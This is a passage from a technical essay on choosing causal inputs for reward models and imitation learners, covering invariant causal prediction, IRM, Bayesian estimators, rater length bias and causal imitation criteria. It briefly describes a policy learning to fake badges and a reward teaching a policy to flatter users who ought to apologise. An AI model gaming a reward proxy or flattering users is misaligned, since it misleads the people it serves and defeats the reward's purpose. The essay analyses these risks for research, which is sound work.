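ICP's guarantee concerns the intersection of the accepted sets. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) characterizes all the invariant sets. Under two conditions on the environments, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the target and none of its descendants. In the rating example, the only such sets are {C, L} and {C, L, M}. Formatting can be included because it adds no information about the rating once length is known. Any other input that is neither a cause nor a descendant can likewise be included, so there are generally many invariant sets, and the direct causes form the smallest one.

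Patel's *parent activation* condition requires the environments to change the relation between the target and any set of features that omits a direct cause. The condition failed above when length had the same variance in both sections, which let {C} pass. *Descendant activation* requires the same for any set that includes a descendant of the target. If the badge noise had variance 1 in both sections, {C, L, B} would pass, because its coefficients would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 in each.

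If parent activation fails, ICP may miss causes. If only descendant activation fails, the intersection is still correct, because {C, L} passes the invariance test along with {C, L, B}. But an analyst who picked the most accurate invariant set would choose {C, L, B} and train a reward model that uses badges. Many methods built for prediction favour accuracy in this way.

Parent activation can fail even when every cause varies. Patel simulated targets that level off, so that a large shift in one cause moves the target onto a flat part of the curve, where the other causes have almost no influence. A five-star rating scale could behave like this. If nearly all the answers in one environment are good enough to get five stars, changes in length there reveal little about how raters respond to length. The graph does not show whether this has happened, and Patel notes that data cannot confirm parent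 activation either.

### How reliable the invariance test is

With finite data, ICP's guarantee depends on how often the test in its first step wrongly rejects the true set of causes. If that rate exceeds α, the guarantee weakens by the excess. Patel compared several tests, each with a nominal error rate of 0.05, on simulated data with ten inputs and five environments. Each test was applied to the true causes, so every rejection was an error.

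One test design grouped records with similar predicted values and compared prediction errors across environments within each group. When the relations were linear, it rejected the true causes 49.3% of the time. With such a test, ICP's nominal 95% guarantee would drop to about 51%. Records with similar predicted values can have very different inputs, so the grouping did not make the environments comparable.

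Another design used the residual-based test of Shah and Peters to check whether the target is independent of the environment given the inputs. It rejected the true causes in every run with linear relations and in at least 97% of runs with the other shapes Patel tried. The test has to predict the environment from the inputs, and large shifts leave hardly any uncertainty in that prediction. The test's errors then no longer meet the conditions its theory requires.

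Patel's preferred design uses a more flexible regression and groups records by the inputs themselves. It shuffles the environment labels within groups to see how large a difference could arise by chance. Its error rates ranged from 0.06 to 0.087, depending on the shape of the relations. It always rejected sets that lacked a cause, but it rejected a set that also included an effect of the target only 28% of the time. Taking the smallest accepted set or the intersection of the accepted sets guards against this weakness, provided the test also accepts the true causes.

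Patel's results show that two requirements of ICP conflict. Environments must differ enough to break non-causal relations, but they must also overlap, because one can only compare how the target responds to inputs they share. Both requirements may be hard to meet with preference data. Answers on a programming site differ greatly from answers on a medical forum, so a test that compares raters' responses to them will rely mostly on extrapolation.

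### The cost of searching

Each added input doubles the number of subsets to test, so 40 inputs have about a trillion. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding an invariant set is NP-hard, even with two environments, linear relations and every covariance known exactly. No algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

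A set is invariant here if its regression coefficients are the same in both environments. The question is whether at least one invariant set has nonzero coefficients. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into this question. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three statements of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false". Solving it means choosing values for the variables so that every clause contains at least one correct statement.

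Of the eight ways three statements can be true or false, seven satisfy the clause. For every clause, Gu and colleagues create one input for each of these seven combinations, and they add a single extra input for the whole formula. In the first environment the inputs are uncorrelated and all have coefficient 1, so an invariant set must also have coefficients of 1 in the second. They choose the second environment's correlations so that a set has these coefficients only if it contains the extra input and exactly one input per clause, and the chosen combinations agree on which statements are true. An invariant set therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

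The translation preserves the number of solutions, so the problem remains hard even when there is at most one invariant set. It also remains hard under the stricter comparison of whole distributions that ICP uses. In ordinary sparse regression, fast methods that miss the best set of inputs can still predict fairly well, but Gu and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee even a reasonably close approximation to an invariant predictor in every case.

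These worst-case results come from problems built to be difficult, and real data may have structure that makes the search easier. If the direct causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, each input can be checked alone. In the rating example, C and L each have the same coefficient in both sections when used alone, while M's changes from 0.25 to 0.4 and B's from 0.69 to 0.5. A more general condition is that every direct cause belongs to some invariant set of at most k inputs. The search then only has to examine sets up to that size, and its running time grows roughly as the number of inputs to the power k.

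Gu and colleagues' own estimator uses this idea. It minimises

pooled squared error + γ × Σ w(j)|β(j)|

where β(j) is the coefficient of input j, and w(j) measures how much predictions vary between environments in the most stable small set that contains j. With γ = 0 this is ordinary regression on the pooled data. If the condition on small sets holds and the environments expose every misleading input, a large enough γ leaves only the invariant predictor. Intermediate values keep some weight on unstable inputs, which can improve predictions in a new environment that resembles the old ones. For a reward model this compromise is risky, because a policy that learns to fake badges will not keep to environments that resemble the old ones.

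Discarding most inputs before looking for invariance also saves time. Peters and colleagues show that if a preliminary step keeps all the direct causes with probability at least 1 − α, ICP's guarantee falls only to 1 − 2α. A Markov blanket search could be that step, since under its assumptions the blanket contains every direct cause. It would reduce the rating example to {C, L, B}, and ICP would then remove the badge. However, if the preliminary step drops a direct cause, later tests cannot recover it.

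### Invariant risk minimization

ICP needs a list of meaningful inputs, and text or images do not come with one. A single pixel is not a cause of anything a designer would recognise. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed training a neural network to construct suitable inputs. Their method, IRM, learns a representation Φ, which turns the raw data into features, and a predictor w on top of it:

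minimise Σ R(e, w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w also minimises R(e, w′∘Φ) over all w′, for every environment e

Here R(e, f) is the average loss of the predictor f in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, minimizes the same sum without the condition. The condition requires that, given the features from Φ, the same w has the lowest possible loss in every environment. A representation that included the badge should fail this condition, since the best weight on the badge differs between environments.

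This is an optimisation problem inside another one, and it is impractical for large networks. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a substitute called IRMv1. In IRMv1, Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is just a number fixed at 1:

minimise Σ [ R(e, Φ) + λ × (slope of R(e, w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The penalty is zero when slightly scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. This condition is easy to compute but weak. Patel points out that the condition behind IRM concerns only the target's average given the features, whereas ICP compares the target's whole distribution given the features.

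In the rating example, suppose linear predictors use correctness (C), length (L) and the badge (B), with squared error as the loss, in the same two sections. The predictor C + 0.5L satisfies IRM's condition and has a mean squared error of 1 in both sections. A predictor with weights of about 1.02 on correctness, 0.35 on length and 0.08 on the badge also satisfies the condition, because rescaling it does not reduce its error in either section. Its errors are lower, at 0.88 and 0.94. IRM chooses the predictor with the lowest total loss among those that meet its condition, so it would still put weight on the badge even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

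The condition gives only one equation per environment, so here two equations constrain three weights. If only the badge noise differed between the sections, those equations would force the badge's weight to zero. But ICP needs correctness and length to change too in order to identify them as causes, and those changes allow IRM to offset the badge's instability by adjusting the other weights. Four environments in which the three variances changed independently would rule this out.

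In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) studied how many environments IRM needs in a model of classification where some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have one that changes between environments. In the linear case, they showed that the number of environments must exceed the number of changing features. Otherwise, a predictor can use the changing features, satisfy IRM's condition and achieve a lower loss than the invariant predictor. A language model's internal representation has thousands of dimensions, while developers typically have a handful of preference datasets.

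For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that almost satisfies the IRM objective on the training environments but behaves like an ordinarily trained model on data far from those environments. The purpose of IRM is to do better than ordinary training on such data.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that IRM can fail in a much smaller setting. Each example has a label and two bits. One bit agrees with the label at the same rate in every environment, and the other agrees at a rate that varies by environment. Even with unlimited data, IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, can select a predictor that uses the varying bit, and this predictor can do worse in a new environment than one produced by ordinary training. They attribute the problem largely to IRMv1 checking only simple rescalings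 rather than every possible function of the features. IRM is even more fragile with finite samples, because sampling noise alone can make an invariant predictor look slightly unstable.

These are arguments against IRM's particular objective, and the rating example suggests one way to fix it. The predictor that used the badge had different error variances in the two sections, so a method that also compared error variances would reject it, given enough data.

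### Recent estimators

*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) defines a set of inputs as invariant if its regression coefficients and mean squared error are both the same in all environments. It scores each set by how far it departs from this definition, and represents the choice of inputs by variables that can only be 0 or 1. Standard optimisation software can then discard large groups of subsets without examining each one, and report how far its answer could be from the best. The problem is still hard in the worst case, but the analyst can see whether the search has succeeded.

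Two Bayesian methods replace ICP's accept-or-reject decisions with probabilities. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, compute a probability for each set S from

prior(S) × ∏ [ g(y | x(S)) / p(e, y | x(S)) ]

where the product runs over all records. The numerator is the probability of the observed target under one relation fitted to all environments together, and the denominator is its probability under a relation fitted to that record's environment alone. If S is invariant, the two agree and the ratio is close to 1. For other sets the product shrinks as data accumulate. With many inputs, an approximation estimates a separate probability of inclusion for each input and avoids listing the subsets.

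The method's advantage is that it finds more causes. In simulations with 450 inputs, its rate of exact recovery approached 1 as the number of environments rose to 40. The rates for other invariance methods stayed near zero, mainly because those methods had to discard most inputs first, including some true causes. On yeast data with more than 6,000 genes, Wu and colleagues checked predictions against held-out experiments that deleted single genes. Their method made 371 correct predictions, about 5.5 times as many as ICP with preliminary screening, and a larger share of its testable predictions were correct.

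But the method lacks ICP's protection when the environments are uninformative. The proof that it finds the right set assumes that only one invariant set exists. Patel's characterisation implies that this is false whenever the data include an input that is neither a cause nor a descendant. The ratio is equally good for {C, L} and {C, L, M}, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the probability spreads over several sets in such cases. With a prior that favoured smaller sets, the method would choose correctly here.

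In *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction*, Madaleno, Sand and colleagues (2025) fit one regression with all the inputs instead of testing subsets. They let each coefficient vary between environments and select the inputs whose coefficients are clearly nonzero and nearly constant. In tests with up to 20 variables, the method's running time grew far more slowly than ICP's. In a simulation of how long buses wait at stops, it found both true causes, the number of passengers boarding and the number alighting, while ICP found only the number boarding.

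A single regression on all the inputs causes a problem when some of them are effects of the target. In the rating example, it gives correctness a coefficient of 0.5 in one section and 0.8 in the other, because the badge takes over more of correctness's role in one section than in the other. A method that looks for constant coefficients would therefore reject correctness and length along with the badge. Madaleno and colleagues report good results on simulated data that include effects of the target, so the problem may often be mild, but their theorem about constant coefficients does not protect against it. Restricting the inputs to those fixed before the rating would prevent the problem.

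Zhang and colleagues also offer a procedure for when the environments are too similar to identify every cause. For each input, it searches for the most nearly invariant set without that input. If even that set clearly departs from invariance, every invariant set must include the input, so the procedure declares it a direct cause. As the sample grows, the rate of false declarations stays below a chosen level, as in ICP, and in their experiments the procedure detected more true causes than ICP. In the rating example, {C, L} passes without formatting or the badge, so the procedure would declare neither a cause. Every set without length fails, so it would declare length a cause, just as it would correctness.

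## Causes of a rating or an expert's action versus the intended inputs

With enough data and suitable environments, the methods described so far identify both correctness and length as causes of the rating in the example, because raters respond to both. The designers wanted only correctness. A better discovery method would not help them, because these methods would already have found the true causes of the rating.

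Suppose two teams design rewards for the same site. One wants a reward that depends only on correctness. The other believes longer answers are more thorough and wants C + 0.5L, the same score the raters give. Both teams have the same records. If they changed the length or correctness of some answers and collected new ratings, they would get the same results, because the raters' behaviour doesn't depend on what either team wants. A method that uses only these records and experiments must return the same inputs to both teams, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

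The teams differ only in their intended reward, which nobody recorded. They could record some of it, for example by paying careful checkers to score a sample of answers for correctness alone. Or they could assume something about how ratings differ from the intended reward, such as that any influence of length is unwanted. In both cases, the designers supply the extra information.

An intended input may also have no effect on the rating. If raters can't check an answer's citations, the accuracy of the citations doesn't affect the rating, so a correct causal feature selection method will drop it, however much the designers care about it.

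### How raters respond to length and flattery

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Before rating, participants said how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and creativity, but they were not asked about length. Of the twelve text features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings among answers to the same prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

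This is an association, and length may partly stand in for content that Chen and colleagues did not measure. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an experiment. The researchers had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare them. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the original choices could not show whether the lawyers were responding to quality or length. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

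If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference, measured above chance, is associated with length. But a longer document may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting it may have changed its quality in other ways. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) similarly notes that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that some users explicitly ask for length. If raters respond only to detail, a search would drop length once detail is recorded, but would keep it if they also respond to length itself.

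*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on flattery in advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people read about a dilemma in which most outside observers thought the user was in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either affirmed the user or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot that either affirmed them or did not. In both, compared with the other participants, those who received affirming answers rated them about 9% higher in quality. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

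The kind of answer each person received was assigned at random, so the affirming answers caused the higher ratings. The experiments do not isolate which part of the answer was responsible, because affirming answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A discovery method that kept affirmation as an input would describe these raters correctly, and a policy trained on the resulting reward would learn to affirm people who ought to apologise.

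Ratings can even fall as an intended input improves. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between clinical answers with scores on a detailed safety checklist. The preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical scores. Causal discovery on such labels could drop safety as an input or keep it with the wrong sign.

### Groups of raters as environments

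If some raters like long answers and others don't, their disagreement might show that length is a matter of taste, while correctness would matter to all of them. The previous section gave one case where this works. The table extends it to four pairs of rater groups. In every pair, C, L and the noise each have variance 1.

| Ratings in group 1 | Ratings in group 2 | Covariance of C and L | Coefficient on C, used alone | Coefficients on C and L, used together |
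|---|---|---|---|---|
| C + 0.5L | C | 0 | 1, 1 | (1, 0.5), (1, 0) |
| C + 0.5L | C | 0.4 | 1.2, 1 | (1, 0.5), (1, 0) |
| C + 0.5L | C + 0.5L | 0 | 1, 1 | (1, 0.5), (1, 0.5) |
| C + 0.5L | 0.2C + 0.5L | 0 | 1, 0.2 | (1, 0.5), (0.2, 0.5) |

The top row is the case from the previous section, where full ICP accepts nothing and a test that compares only average ratings given the inputs accepts {C}.

In the second row, longer answers tend to be more correct, so when correctness is used alone, its coefficient in group 1 includes part of the effect of length. The coefficient is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, so the weaker test rejects {C} as well.

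Fitting correctness and length together avoids this problem. The coefficient on correctness is 1 in both groups whatever the covariance, and only the coefficient on length changes. A method that compares coefficients one at a time, as the hierarchical regression of Madaleno and colleagues does, would keep correctness and drop length. The method needs a measurement of length, and its inputs must not include effects of the rating.

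Neither approach helps when the groups share a bias, because nothing in the data shows that the bias is unwanted. If both groups give length a weight of 0.5 and rate similar answers, every set of inputs passes the invariance test, so ICP selects no inputs. If they rate sufficiently different answers, ICP selects {C, L}, as in the two-section example.

In the bottom row, the raters in group 2 can't check facts, so correctness affects their ratings only weakly. Both groups like length equally. The test of averages accepts {L} and rejects {C}, as does comparing coefficients one at a time. Using rater groups this way treats agreement between them as a sign of what the designers want. That is reasonable if the raters are equally competent and differ only in taste. It fails badly if they share a taste, such as the one for length here, but some are less competent than others.

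In the PRISM data, much of the taste for length appears to be shared. Chen and colleagues estimated that people give length an average weight of 0.23, measured in standard deviations of a person's ratings, and that this weight has a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, as their model assumes, only about 9% of people give length zero or negative weight. Comparing typical groups would therefore reveal differences in how much people like length, but not the preference they share.

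Finding the exceptional raters is difficult too. Raters had a median of six conversations each, and feature weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with those from the other half (0.02 on average). Sorting raters by their estimated weights would also split the data on an effect of the ratings, which breaks ICP's assumptions. Remarks made in earlier conversations are a better basis because they precede the rating. People who had asked for shorter answers later gave length less weight, but the difference was modest. When Chen and colleagues used requests from all of a person's other conversations, a difference of one standard deviation in those requests changed the length weight by 0.8 points, compared with an average weight of 5.6.

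### Assumptions about preference data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out what preference data must satisfy before a reward model learned from them can predict choices in new situations. They treat a prompt and its two answers as a treatment, in the sense of a medical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. Three assumptions then let observed choice rates stand for what raters would choose if shown any given pair:

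- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one that the rater would make when shown that prompt and those answers.
- *Unconfoundedness*: no unrecorded factor influences both which texts a rater sees and what the rater prefers.
- *Positivity*: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Positivity can't realistically hold for raw text, because any dataset lacks almost every possible answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about underlying features, such as truthfulness and tone. The features must capture everything about the text that affects the reward, and every combination of feature values must be possible. If complete answers are never short, for instance, the data can't separate the value of completeness from the value of length. When both assumptions hold, a model can predict choices about an unseen answer from seen answers with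 the same features.

Even when all the assumptions hold, they identify the difference between the rewards that raters assign to two answers, which includes the raters' taste for length. The assumptions make a reward model's predictions about raters reliable under new conditions, which is valuable, but they don't connect the raters' reward to the intended one.

Unconfoundedness often fails in practice because in many datasets the raters write their own prompts. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask about specialised topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. Other users ask simpler questions and might dislike the same jargon. A model trained without information about the rater may attribute the experts' preference for jargon to the specialised topic, when it comes from the kind of reader they are.

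They tested a similar problem using HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and have prompts that request assistance, while others concern harmlessness and have prompts that attempt to provoke harmful behaviour. They used a version with synthetic labels added, so that each pair of answers had a preferred answer for each objective, and varied how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt. The reward models received the objective as an input.

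When objective and prompt type always matched in training, a plain reward model correctly predicted 64.1% of new matching choices but only 54.9% of mismatched ones, where guessing would give 50%. When objective and prompt type were unrelated in training, the figures were 60.9% and 60.0%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also built a model that learns one representation of the text, with a separate output for each objective. During training, a second network learns to predict the objective from the representation, while the model learns a representation that prevents this. With a 90% match in training, this model correctly predicted 58.9% of mismatched choices, against 55.9% for the plain model. With a 100% match, it predicted 53.5%, slightly below the plain model's 54.9%.

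The causally motivated design helped only when the data contained some exceptions to learn from. This limits the use of rater groups as environments, because groups that write their own prompts may hardly overlap in the answers they judge. The experiment also had the advantage of knowing what each rater was trying to assess, which real datasets seldom record.

### Targeted interventions and reasons

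Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers should design some comparisons rather than rely only on those users happen to produce. For a given prompt, a developer would generate two answers that differ in a single feature and ask raters which they prefer. The share of comparisons won by the answer with the feature, averaged over the other features, measures the feature's effect on choice. Developers would focus on the comparisons the model is most uncertain about and balance them across groups of raters.

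This is the right remedy for correlates, including features that always vary together in the records. Quality and length almost always varied together in the lawyers' original comparisons, and by reversing the lengths, Yang and colleagues learned something they could not have learned from more comparisons of the original kind. They also had difficulty separating length from useful analysis, which shows how hard it is to change only one property of a text.

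Intervening on an unwanted cause confirms that it affects the rating and measures by how much. It can establish that an extra 100 words raise the rating by half a point, but the designers must still decide whether length should affect the rating.

Asking raters for their reasons, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend, does not fill that gap, because reasons are poor evidence about which features of the text produced a rater's impression. PRISM participants scored how far each attribute had influenced their choice. These scores closely followed how well participants thought the chosen answer did on the same attribute, with a standardised association of 0.55. The association with measured differences in length was only 0.045, even before accounting for those perceptions. Someone who picks the longer answer because it seems more informative will sincerely report that it was informative.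 Such reasons are some evidence of what raters value, which is closer to what the designers need. Specific requests were more informative about length, as the earlier comparison of raters showed.

### What an expert used and what a learner needs

In imitation learning, the label is the expert's action, so its causes are the inputs the expert used. These inputs, the inputs the learner can see, and the inputs a good action requires can all differ. For example, a driver may respond to a horn that the car's cameras can't record, or hum along to music that has nothing to do with driving well.

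In the simplest case, a causal discovery method that correctly finds the direct causes of an expert's action has found a sufficient set of inputs for imitating the expert. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, proved that a learner can match the expert's results by copying how the expert acts given those causes, if the learner sees all of them and no hidden variable influences both the action and something else in the graph.

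When the learner sees less than the expert, which inputs it should use depends on which outcome matters. Zhang and colleagues consider drone footage of motorway traffic. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the brake lights of the car in front, which the driver also uses. Their graph has arrows from traffic to the brake lights, from both to the driver's acceleration, and from all three to the outcome.

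Their test, the *π-backdoor criterion*, deletes every arrow that leaves the action, so that the action no longer affects anything. A set of inputs passes if the learner can see all of them and, in this altered graph, the action and the outcome are independent given those inputs. Any remaining association would come from something that influenced both, and the learner would fail to reproduce it.

For safety as the outcome, no set passes. After the deletion, the route

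acceleration ← light → safety

is still open, and only knowledge of the light would block it. In a simple version where every variable takes two values, the expert's average outcome is 1, the best possible. A learner that copies how often the expert accelerates in each traffic state gets 0.5, the same as random choice, and no other policy based on traffic alone does better.

If the arrow from the light to the outcome is missing, the answer changes. This might be the case for fuel use, which depends on traffic and acceleration but not on anyone's brake light. The routes that remain are

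acceleration ← light ← traffic → fuel use

acceleration ← traffic → fuel use

and knowing the traffic blocks both. The learner can therefore match the expert's fuel use without ever seeing the light, even though the light was a direct cause of the expert's actions. The driver, the footage and the causes of acceleration are the same in both cases. Only the outcome is different, and it determines whether the available inputs are enough.

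Zhang and colleagues proved that the criterion exactly determines whether the graph alone guarantees that an imitator can match the expert. If some set passes, copying the expert's behaviour given that set reproduces the expert's outcome distribution, even though nobody has recorded the outcome. If no set passes, matching the expert is impossible in at least one model that fits the graph. Even then, the actual values in the data occasionally allow an imitator to match the expert.

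### Several actions in a row

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extended the criterion to a series of actions. The extended criterion works backwards from the last action. For each action, the graph shows all later actions as depending on the learner's inputs instead of the expert's. Then either some visible set must pass the test above, or the action must no longer affect the outcome.

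One of their graphs could describe a packing job. An expert takes a customer's order by telephone and enters a code, which a printer puts on the box. When the item arrives later, the expert reads the code to choose the padding. Whether the item survives depends on the padding and on the item itself. The learner has records of everything except the telephone call.

The learner can't enter the right code, because the item has not arrived and the call is missing. If it then chose padding by the code, as the expert did, it would repeat its mistake, but the wrong code does no harm if it looks at the item instead. In the records, the code on the box is the only direct cause of the expert's choice of padding, so a perfect discovery method would return the code and leave out the item, which is the input the learner needs.

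Using every available input is not a safe alternative. With both the code and the item as inputs, the learner would face combinations that never appeared in the expert's records, such as a code for books on a box of glasses. Kumor and colleagues also give graphs in which an extra visible input biases the learner's policy, and others in which the learner must use an input the expert ignored.

Both versions of the criterion are designed to match the expert, so they reproduce the expert's faults. They also need the causal graph in advance, which Kumor and colleagues describe as a fundamental requirement for any agent acting in an environment with hidden variables. Discovery methods might supply part of the graph, but the arrows into an unrecorded outcome must come from someone who knows what the outcome is and what affects it.

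### When an observation is worth having

A different approach starts from the goal instead of an expert's actions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal graphs with decision variables, which the agent chooses, and utility variables, which it tries to maximise. An observation has *value of information* if the agent can achieve a higher average utility with it than without it.

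They proved that the graph shows where this is possible. Let D be the decision, U the utilities that D can affect and X the observation. X has no value if

X is independent of U, given D and all the other observations.

If the graph implies this independence, X is worthless in every model that fits the graph. Otherwise, X is valuable in at least one such model, though perhaps not in the real one, and the graph can't show how valuable X is.

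Their main example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. Race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the student's education, and education determines the grade. Gender is assumed to have no effect on any of these. The predictor sees gender and high school, and its utility is accuracy. High school has value as an input, but gender does not, and neither does race once the predictor knows the school. Yet an optimal predictor still responds to race indirectly, since a different race could have led to a different school and so to a different prediction. Removing the school from the inputs ends this influence, but race would then have value if the predictor gained access to it. Developers who worry about an unwanted influence therefore have to check how it affects the permitted inputs, as well as whether it is one of them.

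We can apply the criterion to the rating example by treating the reward model's score as the decision. If utility measures how closely the score matches the *rating*, then correctness, length and the badge have value and formatting has none. These three inputs are again the Markov boundary. If utility measures how closely the score matches *correctness*, and correctness is among the inputs, then only correctness has value.

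If correctness is what matters but nobody has measured it, the result is less obvious. Given the badge and the length of an answer that raters have already scored, the best linear estimate of its correctness is

(B − 0.5L) / 3

Length now has a negative weight. It is unrelated to correctness, but it helps estimate how much the answer's length contributed to its badge. Excluding length as an unwanted cause would make this estimate worse. The records are identical in all three cases, so whether length belongs among the inputs, and with which sign, depends on the goal and on what else is available.

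Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion requires knowing the causal relationships, but point out that designers often know many of them already because they built the system and chose its objective. This is plausible for badges and timestamps, but much less so for a rater's thinking.

### Discovery as a way to shorten the list

One could accept all this and still defend causal discovery as a filter that removes correlates and effects and leaves a person to judge the remaining features. In the rating example, the designers would consider two inputs instead of four. With hundreds of candidate features, the filter could greatly reduce the work, and it would help where human judgement is least useful, since people are bad at guessing which of many correlated features drives a rating. Chen and colleagues' results support this. A survey about abstract attributes missed length, the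 feature with the strongest association, but an analysis of the ratings found it.

This seems a good use of the methods if people can understand the candidate features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider it implausible that anyone could list every feature that affects preferences and label each answer for all of them. If length is missing from the list, the methods may select formatting instead, and designers who reject formatting will leave the effect of length in place.

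If designers have judged an input unwanted, it is better to keep it in the model while fitting to the ratings, and then hold it constant when scoring answers, than to delete it and refit. Deleting it shifts some of its effect onto the inputs correlated with it. In the case where correctness and length had a covariance of 0.4, dropping length raised the coefficient on correctness to 1.2, and if formatting were still in the model, some of the weight would move there. Keeping length in the model during fitting prevents this. With the ratings C + 0.5L, holding length constant then gives a score that varies only with C, with the correct coefficient of 1.

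The filter is weakest on inputs that should matter but did not affect the ratings. A person reviewing the shortlist can remove length, but won't find citation accuracy on it if raters never checked it. The designers would need a separate list of what they want, which is hard to write even for experts. Yang and colleagues also had lawyers score the documents against detailed criteria written by legal experts. In pairs meant to differ in quality, the better document scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 66.9% for direct comparisons. Much of that advantage may come from length. For the pairs they retested, they estimated that the better document would win about 57% of direct comparisons if length were balanced.

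## Tests where the true causes are known

Ordinary preference datasets don't record what caused the ratings, so nobody can check a selection method directly on them. Researchers instead test these methods on data simulated from a known causal graph, or on systems where they can change one variable and measure the effect on another. Such tests show only whether a method finds the causes of the recorded label, which is the easier half of the problem.

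### Finding a target's neighbours

*Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* (Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues, 2010) evaluated a family of search algorithms on real and simulated data. The main algorithm, HITON-PC, looks only for the target's parents and children. It considers variables in order of their association with the target, and discards a variable if it is independent of the target given some small group of those already kept. At the end, it rechecks the variables it has kept. The groups usually contain at most four variables, so the tests need much less data than IAMB's. A longer version, HITON-MB, also looks for the target's spouses.

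The first half of the evaluation used 13 real datasets, which had between 216 and 15,779 records and ranged from an infant-mortality dataset with 86 variables to a drug-discovery dataset with 139,351. Nobody knew the true causes in these data, so Aliferis and colleagues measured how many variables each method selected and how accurately a classifier predicted from them. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

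HITON-PC had a significantly higher AUC than 9 of the 43 alternatives tested, which included other causal methods and no selection at all. Its AUC was significantly lower than that of one alternative and statistically indistinguishable from the other 33. The one better method's AUC was 0.018 higher on average, but it kept a far larger share of the variables. HITON-PC selected significantly fewer variables than 21 of the alternatives and more than 6, all of them causal methods with AUCs 0.06 to 0.10 lower. So when conditions stay the same, causal selection mostly helps by shortening the list of inputs.

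The second half used nine networks of 189 to 801 variables whose true graphs were known. For two of them, Aliferis and colleagues fitted graphs to real measurements of gene activity, one in lung tissue and one in yeast, and then generated new data from those graphs. They scored each method by the average number of arrows between the variables it selected and the target's true neighbourhood, ignoring their direction. A score of 0 means that every selected variable belongs to the neighbourhood, and a score of 1 means that the method did no better than random selection.

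| Method | 200 records | 500 records | 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HITON-PC, after removing likely chance associations | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| HITON-PC | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| HITON-MB | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Ranking by each variable's own association with the target | 0.34–0.39 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Repeatedly dropping the variables with the least weight | 0.52–0.56 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.56–0.57 |
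| Elastic net (regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero) | 0.71–0.78 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.73–0.78 |

With 200 records, simple ranking did better than HITON-PC unless HITON-PC used the preliminary filter. More data helped the causal methods but made simple ranking worse, probably because weak associations with distant variables became detectable. The score doesn't penalise omissions, so a method that returned a single true neighbour would get a perfect 0. Aliferis and colleagues measured omissions separately and still found the causal methods much better overall at recovering direct causes and effects.

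Several non-causal methods predicted the target about as well as the causal ones while selecting variables from all over the graph. In one network, the causal method HITON-PC found all five of a target's neighbours and wrongly selected one other variable nearby. A method that repeatedly dropped low-weight variables found four of the five but also selected many variables scattered across the network. Aliferis and colleagues conclude that good prediction is a very misleading sign that a method has found causes.

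These simulations contained no hidden common causes, which made them easier for the causal methods. Aliferis and colleagues describe them as a minimum standard, because a method that fails under easy conditions is unlikely to succeed under harder ones. They chose not to test whether the methods could tell causes from effects, so in the rating example, a method that returned only the badge would get a perfect score. They left this test out partly because non-causal methods don't try to make the distinction, and partly because experiments or background knowledge can settle direction later.

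### Predicting after an intervention

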